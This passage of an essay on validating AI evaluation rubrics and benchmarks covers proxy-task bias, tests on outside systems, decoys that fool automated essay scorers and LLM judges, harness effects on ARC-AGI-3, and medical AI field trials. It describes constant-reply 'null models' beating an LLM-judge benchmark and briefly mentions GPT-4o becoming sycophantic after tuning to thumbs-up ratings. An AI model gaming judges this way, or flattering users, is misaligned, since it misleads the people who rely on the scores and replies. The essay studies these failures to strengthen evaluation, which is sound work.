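| Preferred by people predicting the AI's decision | 62% | 38% |
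| Preferred by people judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy of people judging the meals when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of people judging the meals when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A team that used the proxy task would have chosen the explanations that most people disliked in the real task. If it had instead asked people after the real task which explanations they preferred, it would have chosen the ones that left people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

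Average accuracy would not have shown the problem either. Over all 24 meals, the two kinds of explanation differed by only about 1.5 percentage points, because the AI was right three-quarters of the time and the explanations made little difference when it was right. The patient-advice team should include cases where the chatbot gives bad advice, analyse them separately, and tell participants afterwards what was wrong.

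Buçinca and colleagues think that attention explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's decision have to study its explanations, whereas people judging a meal can just accept the recommendation. In a further study, the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud as they judged the meals. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy experiment. Talking through their reasoning had probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. The small sample makes this only a hint, but it is a reason not to collect the main performance data while participants are thinking aloud.

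Rating a transcript is also a proxy task. A rater with a rubric reads every line and looks for each item, but a worried patient may skim a long reply and act on one sentence. So the rater could correctly give full marks for a warning the patient never reads.

Opinion is still the right measure for some constructs. If a rubric is meant to measure how comforting a chatbot is, researchers have to ask people whether they felt comforted. The question should not repeat the rubric's description of comforting behaviour. The answers are also not evidence that the chatbot's medical advice was good.

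### Favouring the researcher's version

Opinions are also unreliable when participants can guess which answer the researcher wants. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this effect in *"Yours is Better!"* (2012) with 450 men in Bangalore, who were either students at an elite university or auto rickshaw drivers. An interviewer showed each man a short video on two phones, mentioned that one phone used her new video player, and asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same.

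In the first experiment, the phones and videos were identical. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other, and 56 thought they looked the same. Those with a preference favored the interviewer's phone by 2.5 to 1. When a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator, the ratio was 5 to 1.

In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by lowering its resolution and halving its frame rate. The table shows how many of the 50 men in each group preferred each video.

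| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, no video linked to the interviewer | 4 | 38 |
| Drivers, local interviewer linked to the worse video | 18 | 29 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer linked to the worse video | 27 | 19 |
| Students, no video linked to the interviewer | 1 | 47 |
| Students, foreign interviewer linked to the worse video | 10 | 38 |

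The drivers' preference for the worse video was not statistically significant by itself, but the shift from 4 men to 27 was. Dell and colleagues could not separate the effect of the foreign interviewer from that of the translator, who was always present when she interviewed drivers. The exact ratios may not apply to other countries or to online studies. But the foreign interviewer's remark also influenced the students, who had a similar social status to the interviewers and plenty of experience with technology.

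Many of the men gave detailed technical reasons for preferring one of two identical videos, such as a better frame rate or smoother colours, so politeness alone did not seem to explain their answers. A team can't rule out this bias by checking that participants' explanations sound thoughtful.

More recent work suggests that participants can be biased towards a product without knowing who made it. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as colour or font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77 percent of participants preferred the one labelled "new".

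The label also had a modest effect on performance. People missed their target 9.7 percent less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2 percent fewer errors on the "new" keyboard. Measuring performance therefore reduces the bias but may not remove it, so participants shouldn't know which version is new, even in a study that doesn't ask for their opinions.

The patient-advice team can give each participant only one chatbot, with a neutral name. It can choose someone to run the sessions who doesn't know which version each participant has. That person should not mention having built either version. At the end, the team can ask participants what they thought the study was testing, and check whether those who guessed correctly had different results.

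### Checking a benchmark's central distinction

A study with human participants can use raters instead of subjects if it tests whether people recognise the distinction on which a framework depends.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models infer people's values from their choices or only their superficial preferences. For example, a user might repeatedly choose AI agents that avoid harm and write formally over agents that correct past errors and write informally. From these choices, the model has to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding agent that writes informally or an error-correcting agent that writes formally. The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value. Nine models averaged 0.30, below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

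This score is meaningful only if avoiding harm is a deeper matter than formality. To check, Ashkinaze and colleagues had 41 crowdworkers rate pairs of values and pairs of preferences on a scale from −2 (deep value) to +2 (shallow preference). The supposed values averaged −0.98 and the supposed preferences averaged 0.34, a difference of about one standard deviation. Excluding ratings at the midpoint, 70 percent of ratings fell on the side the researchers expected.

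The paper also gives a figure of about 90 percent for the 20 pairs of preferences in the final benchmark, but this figure comes from the same ratings the researchers had used to discard any pair that people did not, on average, consider shallow. The 70 percent figure doesn't have this problem. Ratings from a new group of crowdworkers could provide an independent figure for the final 20 pairs.

Two further checks tested the text of the scenarios. In one, people learned which of two values a user held and predicted which agent the user would choose. They picked the agent with that value in 182 of 200 trials. In the other, people learned which combinations of value and preference the two agents represented, and matched the agents to these combinations correctly in 205 of 210 trials.

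The researchers aimed for at least 200 trials in each experiment, which gives 80 percent power to distinguish 60 percent accuracy from guessing if the trials are independent. If each person completed several trials, the effective sample size was smaller, but this hardly matters for results as high as 91 and 98 percent.

These checks are good evidence that the materials contain the distinction Ashkinaze and colleagues intended. But none of the three gave people the same task as the models, which had to infer the value from examples and then choose between new combinations. If people also followed the superficial preference 70 percent of the time, a score of 0.30 would look ordinary. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than raw scores.

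A human-subject study could also test whether the score matters to users. Participants could delegate some choices to an assistant built on either a high-scoring or a low-scoring model, without knowing which, and later decide which of its choices to keep.

### Sighted raters before blind users

Teams sometimes have good reasons to begin with raters even when the framework is about users' experience. Audio description is narration that tells blind and low-vision people what is happening on screen. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (Do, Barajas and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for judging it on six dimensions, including accuracy, consistency and timing. Two blind professionals helped shape the framework. One, who checks the quality of audio descriptions for a living, pointed out accurate narration that was useless because it talked over important dialogue.

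One study used 30 descriptions of ten videos, some written by volunteers and some by AI models. Three accessibility experts who had not worked on the framework rated the descriptions to establish reference scores. Then 25 other people and 19 AI models rated the same descriptions. Of the 25 people, 21 were graduate students with no experience of audio description. The people and the models matched the experts about equally well, with the people slightly ahead on most dimensions. However, the models' explanations were often too vague to help anyone improve a description.

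To hide where each description came from, Do and colleagues gave every description a synthetic voice from the same software, labelled the versions A to C, and changed which letter stood for which source from one video to the next. A team comparing two chatbots could similarly give both the same name, layout and typing speed.

Do and colleagues left blind users until later for two main reasons. Raters have to see the screen to judge whether a description of it is accurate. The team also did not want to use blind people's time on a framework that raters might be unable to apply consistently, because accessibility researchers already rely heavily on a small population of blind participants. The work was tiring even for the people who took part, who each had to give 180 ratings.

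These are sensible reasons, but the study doesn't test whether blind viewers understand or enjoy a video more when its description scores higher, which is the most important question. It also can't show whether the six dimensions are the ones that matter most to them. Agreement with sighted experts is weak evidence on either point. As Do and colleagues acknowledge, raters can match the experts' scores just by staying near the middle of the scale.

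Refining the framework with sighted raters first also risks losing dimensions that matter to blind users. Do and colleagues are considering whether to restructure or replace dimensions that people can't rate consistently. Raters varied most on whether a description preserves the video's meaning and intent without distortion. That may be hard to score but still matter a great deal to someone who can't see the screen. The team plans to ask blind users which dimensions are meaningful, and it would be wise to do so before dropping any.

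A small human-subject study could run alongside this work. Blind viewers would watch several videos, each with either a high-scoring or a low-scoring description chosen at random, and answer questions about who did what and why. The questions would not mention the six dimensions. If each viewer experienced both kinds of description, about 34 people might be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. VideoA11y, an earlier video accessibility project, recruited 40 blind and low-vision participants, so a study of this size is feasible.

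## Testing the framework on systems that were not built to it

A human-subject study can show that people do better with a chatbot built to a rubric than with an otherwise identical one. It doesn't show whether the rubric works on chatbots that somebody else made, which are what most people who use a published rubric want to score. A team can investigate this question of external validity by scoring four kinds of system.

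| Systems to score | Expected result if the framework is sound | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Systems whose makers had not seen the framework | Scores follow an independent measure | The framework measures how closely a system follows it |
| Systems already known to be good or bad | The good ones score higher | The items miss the construct, or raters can't apply them |
| Decoys | Low scores | A shortcut can earn the points |
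| Good systems that ignore the framework's conventions | High scores | The framework rewards its author's style |

### Chatbots from other makers

For the first test, the patient-advice team could collect 40 chatbots that other companies released before the rubric existed. The team would give each chatbot the same patient cases and have blinded raters score the conversations.

The team also needs an independent measure, such as how often test patients choose the right next step. Suppose the 40 chatbots all score between 2 and 5 out of 12, far below the team's own 11. They may give poor advice, or the rubric may mostly describe how the team's chatbot happens to talk. The team can tell which is true only with the independent measure. Presgraves' ratings are ambiguous in the same way, since nobody knows whether the other five systems scored below Airi because they were less autonomous or because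 they were less like Airi.

Larsen and colleagues similarly applied their framework for classifying claims about validity to existing research, whose authors could not have followed it. They also used the framework to defend claims about itself, which is weaker support.

A framework can pass this test overall and still fail for one group. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and has a program called e-rater that scores the essays. A study summarised in ETS's compendium *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014) found that e-rater and human raters gave almost identical average scores to most groups of test takers. The exception was test takers from mainland China, who got much higher scores from e-rater than from people. Those from Taiwan showed no such gap, so the writers' first language does not explain it. The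 finding supported ETS's practice of using e-rater only to check a human score, with another person reading the essay if the two scores differ. A team scoring chatbots should likewise look for makers, languages or types of case where the rubric's results differ from the independent measure.

### Systems of known quality

The second test needs fewer systems. The team asks people who have never seen the rubric to name clearly good and clearly bad chatbots, then checks whether the good ones score higher. With four of each, a rubric that ranked chatbots at random would have a 1 in 70 chance of putting all four good ones above all four bad ones.

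A rubric can easily pass this test without measuring the quality of advice, because a very bad chatbot is usually bad at everything. It may write short, clumsy replies as well as give poor advice, so a rubric that measured only length would sort the eight chatbots correctly. The team can make the test harder by including bad chatbots that write long, polished replies, and chatbots of middling quality.

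People can also serve as the known good systems. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games before launch. People can solve all of the games. If they had done badly, the benchmark could hardly have measured an ability that people are supposed to have. But ARC Prize also used human testing to set the difficulty, so the human result isn't completely independent of the benchmark.

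### Decoys

*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) describes a study in which ETS had experts try to mislead e-rater, several years before using it on GRE essays. According to ETS, 27 people took part, including linguistics professors, students and some of its own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater works and wrote 63 essays, some meant to score higher than they deserved and others lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, scored the same essays.

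E-rater scored 26 of the 30 essays that their writers expected it to overrate above the human readers' average. In eight cases, the gap was at least two points on a scale from 1 to 6. Overall, e-rater came within a point of the readers about 65 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent in a separate study of ordinary essays. The two human readers came within a point of each other 92 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for ordinary essays. The agreement ETS had found on ordinary essays therefore did not hold for essays by people trying to exploit the program.

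The figure of 26 out of 30 probably overstates the writers' success. At the time, e-rater rarely gave very low scores, so it would have overrated many bad essays that nobody had written to fool it. A team that tests decoys should also score some ordinary bad systems. If both get 6 out of 12, the rubric is lenient towards bad systems in general, and the decoys have not exposed a particular shortcut.

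In a later summary also titled *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions flag one kind of misleading essay and send it straight to human raters. Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes a program designed to show that incoherent essays could get high scores from several scoring engines. ETS researchers reported in 2018 that e-rater could flag essays from that program too. Flags like these catch known kinds of misleading essays but don't change what earns a high score, so someone new should write the next set.

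Decoys have also received high scores from language models that act as judges. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", which give the same reply to every request. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where an automated judge compares each reply with one from a reference model, their best decoy had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the best verified result from a real model. The decoy also beat the best real model on a second benchmark and roughly matched it on a third. The researchers built it without using any of the benchmarks' questions.

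These win rates are dated, because the judge was a GPT-4 model from 2023 and current judges are much more capable. Some newer evaluations also don't use a language-model judge. TheoPhysEval compares numbers, and ARC-AGI-3 records whether the player solved the game and in how many moves, so there is no judge for a fixed reply to fool. But a framework for something like bedside manner still needs a judge of some kind. Its owners should test decoys on the judge they use, and again whenever they replace it.

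A decoy that scores high proves that the shortcut exists, but low scores are only weak evidence that there is none. Zheng and colleagues' first attempts, which were written only to sound persuasive, won less than 1 percent of comparisons. If they had stopped there, the judge would have looked robust. Even if 30 decoys of one kind all fail, the true pass rate for that kind could be as high as about 10 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), and cleverer kinds would still be untested.

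For this reason, a team should report a pass rate instead of failing the framework as soon as one decoy passes. The rate can also replace the invented figure of 0.90 for the chance that a bad chatbot built to the rubric scores high. If 12 of 20 decoys passed, the estimate would be 0.60, and a high score would raise an undecided observer's confidence that the chatbot is good from 0.5 to 0.62. This estimate is rough because people who build decoys try to avoid the real quality, while ordinary developers may achieve some of it as they build to the rubric. A team can publish the pass rate and give the recipe only to the framework's owners, so that readers can't use the report to cheat.

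### Good systems that ignore the conventions

A framework can pass the first three tests and still reward its author's style. If most good chatbots on the market happen to share that style, the scores will match quality fairly well. The bias will show only when a good system with a different style scores too low.

A chatbot modelled on an experienced emergency nurse might respond to a patient reporting crushing chest pain with one sentence telling them to call an ambulance. The reply might score 3 out of 12 because it doesn't ask about medicines, acknowledge the patient's fear or summarise a plan. If doctors who haven't seen the rubric consider this the best possible reply, the low score is evidence against the rubric.

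The experts who tested e-rater also tried to write essays that it would underrate. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement by the National Council of Teachers of English opposing machine scoring, notes that the underrated essays included some with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. A program that looks for stock transition phrases may miss a transition that readers can follow without one.

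The experts found it harder to make the program score an essay too low than too high. Only 10 of their 24 predictions came true, and no gap was larger than two points. It is easier to write a bad essay with good surface features than a good essay without them, and a team will probably have similar trouble finding good unconventional chatbots. The team could ask experts for the best consultation they have seen, without giving them any criteria, or look at services in other countries and at telephone advice lines.

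A low score for a system that wasn't built to the framework doesn't necessarily mean the framework is flawed, because some conventions protect people in ways that a single consultation won't reveal. For example, asking about medicines makes no difference to most patients but may occasionally save a life. For each item the system missed, the team should ask the item's author what harm leaving it out would cause. If the author can't name any, the item is probably a matter of style.

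### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Once a team has scored a varied group of systems, it can also examine how the scores relate to other measures. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the method in a 1959 paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A new test needs both convergent evidence, which is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence, which is weaker agreement between measures of different constructs. The invented table below is based on scores for the same 40 chatbots under two rubrics, neither of which the chatbots' makers had seen.

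| Correlation of the rubric's score with | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|
| Test patients who choose the right next step | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Doctors' overall preference, without the rubric | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Fluency of the replies | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Length of the replies | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The first two rows are convergent evidence, and both rubrics look sound on those alone. The last two rows reveal a problem with rubric B, whose scores correlate more strongly with reply length than with anything that matters to patients. Rubric A's small correlation with length is not a concern, since a good reply sometimes has to be longer.

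Essay scoring has had this problem. Perelman recounts in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that advocates first justified automated scoring by how closely it matched human graders, and that this proved insufficient. One study in ETS's collection suggests that e-rater tends to overvalue long essays. A program can agree with human graders on most essays partly by measuring length.

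Campbell and Fiske warned that two measures may agree because they share a method. ETS compared GRE essay scores with coursework by the same students. When trained essay raters graded the coursework, its correlation with the essay scores, averaged over two human raters, was 0.38. When the professors' grades for the same coursework were used instead, the correlation was 0.16. Some of the 0.38 may reflect what trained raters look for rather than how well the students write, although professors' grades also vary for other reasons. For chatbots, agreement between two rubrics applied by the same automated judge is weak evidence that either is valid, much weaker than agreement between a rubric and what patients do.

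With 40 chatbots, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.77, no matter how many conversations each chatbot has. With ten chatbots, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89, which includes both no correlation and a very strong one.

### How a narrow sample distorts the pattern

A team that collects correlations only from systems built to its framework can get almost any pattern, because those systems differ too little from one another. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation between the rubric's score and another measure across all chatbots. Let u be the standard deviation of the rubric's scores in the narrow sample, divided by their standard deviation across all chatbots. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the narrow sample is

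r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

Suppose that chatbots built to rubric A all score between 10 and 12, so that u is 0.25. The correlation between their scores and the right next step then falls from 0.60 to 0.18, which makes a sound rubric look nearly worthless.

Rubric B can look better than it is when tested only on chatbots built to it. Because it rewards length, these chatbots all write replies close to the maximum length. If length varies only a fifth as much among them as it did across all chatbots, it can explain little of the difference in their scores.

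| Correlation of the score with | A, all chatbots | A, only those built to it | B, all chatbots | B, only those built to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right next step | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Length | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

(The 0.42 assumes a correlation of 0.15 between length and the right next step across all chatbots.) In the narrow sample, B shows exactly the pattern that Campbell and Fiske recommend and seems to be the better of the two, even though it is still just as biased towards length.

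Testing organisations sometimes reverse the formula to estimate what the correlation would have been in a full sample. That correction is unreliable here because it assumes that the high scorers are ordinary members of the population who happened to score high. These chatbots scored high because their makers targeted the items, which may have changed how the score relates to quality. The only dependable remedy is to add systems that were not built to the framework.

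Scores can also bunch together because of the scorer. At the time of ETS's comparison, e-rater gave fewer very high and very low scores than people did. Its scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the grades trained raters gave to coursework, compared with 0.31 for a single human rater's scores. ETS suggests that the bunching may partly explain e-rater's lower correlation.

### One model, two scores: ARC-AGI-3

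Systems from other makers also have to run on the framework's equipment, and the choice of equipment can matter as much as the choice of system. For language models, this equipment is called a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes it as the software around a model that sets which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with this harness, according to The Decoder. The company then ran the model with two features of OpenAI's interface switched on. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled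 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

ARC Prize defended its standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, but later began reporting results from both that harness and one adapted for OpenAI's models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100 percent with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

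Astra's 70.3 percent is the score to compare with another company's model under the same conditions. The 100 percent is the relevant score for someone deciding whether to buy OpenAI's product with those features switched on. Comparing that 100 percent with a rival's standard score would be a mistake, because the rival's own memory features might raise its score just as much.

Choosing which figure to use when comparing Astra with people is harder. ARC Prize thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But people remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapted harness, which lets the model keep its reasoning, seems closer to the human conditions in this respect. ARC Prize itself used the adapted harness when it compared the earlier GPT-6 Astra with people, and the model needed fewer moves than the typical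 human player on 96 percent of levels.

Neither harness measures the model's ability alone. The standard score depends partly on how well a model takes notes, which is a method effect of the kind Campbell and Fiske described. Even an identical interface may put some models at a disadvantage. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features.

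The adapted harness raises a different worry, because OpenAI proposed the two features after seeing a low score. The features are general, so they do not target the games, but a dependence audit should still record any change to a test that follows disappointing results. ARC Prize could reduce this worry by letting every company nominate its own harness before it sees any scores.

The adapted scores also now fall in a narrow range. Depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the standard harness, but between 96.7 and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. The adapted harness is therefore no longer much use for telling which of two strong models is better.

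### Who should run the tests

The framework's author is the wrong person to choose the systems, since it is easy to pick bad ones that fail and good ones that pass. Authors of rubrics have the same interests as the designers who validated their own tools for predicting violence. An independent replication could work like this:

1. The author freezes the framework and publishes everything a stranger needs to apply it, including the items, the anchors, the raters' instructions, some scored examples and the exact version of any automated judge.
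2. An outside group chooses the systems and the independent measure. Before scoring anything, it publishes a plan stating which results would count as failures.
3. Critics of the framework build the decoys and nominate good systems that break its conventions.
4. Raters who work for neither side score all the systems in random order, without knowing which are decoys.
5. The outside group publishes the results whatever they are. The author may reply but has no veto.

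ETS took the third step seriously. Its researchers argued that critics and sceptics should evaluate automated scoring, and they told the writers how e-rater worked. But ETS ran the study and employed some of the writers. Perelman's later work was more independent because he opposed automated scoring and had no reason to protect it.

An organisation can be independent enough to score a system but not to validate the benchmark it uses. ARC Prize did not build Astra, so it is a more credible scorer of Astra than OpenAI. But ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, so someone else should test whether the benchmark measures the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

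An outside group that rescores the author's old transcripts checks only the scoring. To test the framework itself, the group needs new systems, because any dependence the old ones had on the framework remains. If a decoy passes and the author rewrites the item responsible, the revised framework will catch that decoy, so the outside group has to test it on decoys the author has not seen.

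## Checking the framework against results in real use

A framework can sort other makers' systems correctly and still predict poorly what happens when people use them, because the measure used to check the sorting may have come from a laboratory task. Anyone who chooses a chatbot by its rubric score is predicting how well it will serve real users with their own goals. For example, a health service that replaces a chatbot scoring 6 out of 12 with one scoring 9 expects more of its patients to get the care they need. Testing that prediction requires measuring outcomes in real use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can settle whether its proxy outcomes resemble the real ones.

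### Why one deployed system is not enough

Suppose a health service deploys the team's chatbot, which scores 11 out of 12 on the rubric, and 70 percent of its users get the right care. This result is not evidence for the rubric, because nobody knows what the percentage would have been with a chatbot that scores 5. Adding a comparison group without a chatbot would show whether this one helps, but not whether higher-scoring chatbots help more, since the study would still include only one score.

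With two chatbots, the higher-scoring one would do better about half the time even if the rubric were worthless. A worthless rubric would have a 1 in 6 chance of ranking three chatbots correctly, 1 in 24 for four and 1 in 120 for five. Recruiting more patients makes each chatbot's result more precise but doesn't change these odds.

A company with a long product history may already have the comparisons it needs. Thomas and colleagues describe a collection of past experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. The original experimenters and evaluation experts had reviewed each experiment and judged whether the change was good or bad for searchers. A new evaluation should be able to tell the good changes from the bad ones. The patient-advice team could take 20 past trials of its own product, score both versions from each trial with the rubric, and count how often the version that served patients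 better scores higher. Picking a version at random in each trial would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. The trials should come from before anyone started building the product to satisfy the rubric.

### Steps for a field validation

A team without such a history has to run a new study. For the patient-advice rubric, it could go like this:

1. Choose an outcome that none of the chatbots' makers built to and that somebody else records. Doctors who don't know which chatbot a patient used could judge from hospital and clinic records whether the patient reached the right kind of care within three days.
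2. Fix the predicted relation in advance. The plan might say that each extra point on the rubric should bring at least 2 more patients in 100 to the right care, and name the result that would count as failure.
3. Sample real users and let them bring their own problems, in their own words and at whatever time of day they have them.
4. Follow them for long enough to see the outcome.
5. Compare at least four or five chatbots with widely different scores, and assign patients to them at random. If patients chose for themselves, a chatbot popular with healthy young people would look better than it is.

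The outcome measure chosen in the first step can still be a poor one even if it uses data from real users. Thomas and colleagues recount that Netflix tuned its recommendations to get more clicks, but this did not achieve its real aim of keeping subscribers. OpenAI gave too much weight to thumbs-up ratings when it developed a version of GPT-4o, and the model started to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger.

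The plan in the second step also has to state what the team will count. At Bing, the results of experiments could differ by 20 percent depending on whether analysts averaged over interactions, sessions or people. A team that chose among these after seeing the data could pick the one that best supported its framework.

In the fifth step, a health service can't ethically give patients a chatbot it believes is dangerous, so every chatbot in the study must first pass a safety check. The check narrows the range of scores, which usually makes the relation between score and outcome look weaker than it is. Decoys and very bad systems should therefore be tested in the laboratory.

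### Tasks that resemble real use

The third step matters because unrepresentative tasks can lead to wrong conclusions, as they did about links in the early TREC Web Track. Someone who types an airline's name usually wants its home page, and links help identify that page because many other sites point to it. A test without such searches cannot show how useful links are. Adding more tasks of the same kind would only have made the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

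Bailey and colleagues, as summarised by Thomas and colleagues, found that evaluation scores varied more with how people worded a query than with the topic or the search system. So the patient-advice team can't just list common complaints and write the messages itself.

Health benchmarks often don't resemble real use. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) reviewed benchmarks for systems that help people make sense of their own health data. All those with reusable settings scored a single reply, so none could show what happens when a user misunderstands the reply and asks again. Developers often wrote the scoring criteria without drawing on users' experience, and only one benchmark had a verified scoring method.

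### Near measures in breast screening

The outcome that matters most is usually rare and slow to appear, so researchers measure an earlier outcome that should lead to it. A large Swedish trial measured both kinds of outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard screening, where two radiologists read each X-ray, or to AI-supported screening, where the AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them detect cancers.

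The near measure was sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. The more distant measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. The table also includes the same trial's detection rates, taken from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
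|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Not measured | Not measured |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.41; 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent. The trial therefore shows that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not show that AI support prevented any.

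AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. The next screening would probably have caught some of the other extra cancers, and those women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led only to unnecessary treatment.

Sensitivity can't distinguish these cases, because every extra cancer found raises it. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78 percent. Roughly two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity would therefore have occurred without any fall in interval cancers.

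Interval cancers are only a stand-in for deaths and unnecessary treatment. As Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three analyses measured either, partly because doing so would require a very large trial. Even for interval cancers, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true reduction of 12 percent. Deaths are rarer and take longer to occur.

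Colonoscopy has a similar gap. Sánchez describes a trial by Repici and colleagues in which AI assistance raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Most of the extra adenomas were small, which makes them less likely to become dangerous, and the trial did not measure whether AI assistance reduced cancer.

Longer follow-up can also reveal effects in the opposite direction. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they began using AI routinely. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the decline. But a trial that measured only AI-assisted examinations would not have shown the decline.

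Both screening trials compared care with and without AI. Neither tested whether a benchmark for screening software predicts how many cancers the software finds. That test would require several programs with different benchmark scores.

### Better notes without better results

Scoring medical records against a rubric is also an indirect way to measure whether patients get better. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, tested a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. ReachMD reports that the researchers randomly assigned 52 clinicians to use the tool and 51 to work without it. According to epocrates, reviewers who did not know which group a record came from found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of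 patients in that group and 2.0 percent in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A framework based on the reviewers' criteria would have rated the tool a success. The patients' results neither confirm that nor rule it out. With 9,691 patients and so few failures, the trial could reliably detect only a fall in the failure rate of about a third or more, from 2.0 to roughly 1.3 percent. It probably could not reliably detect even that, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* accurately describes the result as no significant change in short-term outcomes. The version in the trial used GPT-4o, as Michigan Public (2026) notes, so the tool may do better now.

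A study at two Nigerian clinics gives a reason to doubt reviewers' evidence in particular. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had health workers draft a care plan for each patient, which they could revise after reading a language model's feedback. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnoses or treatment decisions. Neither group of physicians knew which plans were the revised ones.

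The academic physicians had only the notes. If a health worker had missed a symptom, neither the physicians nor the model had that information, and a plan could look excellent because it fitted an incomplete description. Raters who score a chatbot's transcript have the same problem, since the transcript contains only what the patient thought to mention. Abaluck and colleagues could detect the problem because they had paid for a second examination of each patient, which is expensive but needs far fewer patients than waiting for rare outcomes.

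### Chatbots alone and in people's hands

A system can also be able to produce the correct answer but fail to convey it to the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Participants had to choose one of five next steps, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

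Bean and colleagues also gave the descriptions directly to the models and then had another language model play the patient. The control group's 47 percent in the table comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
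| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About 43% |

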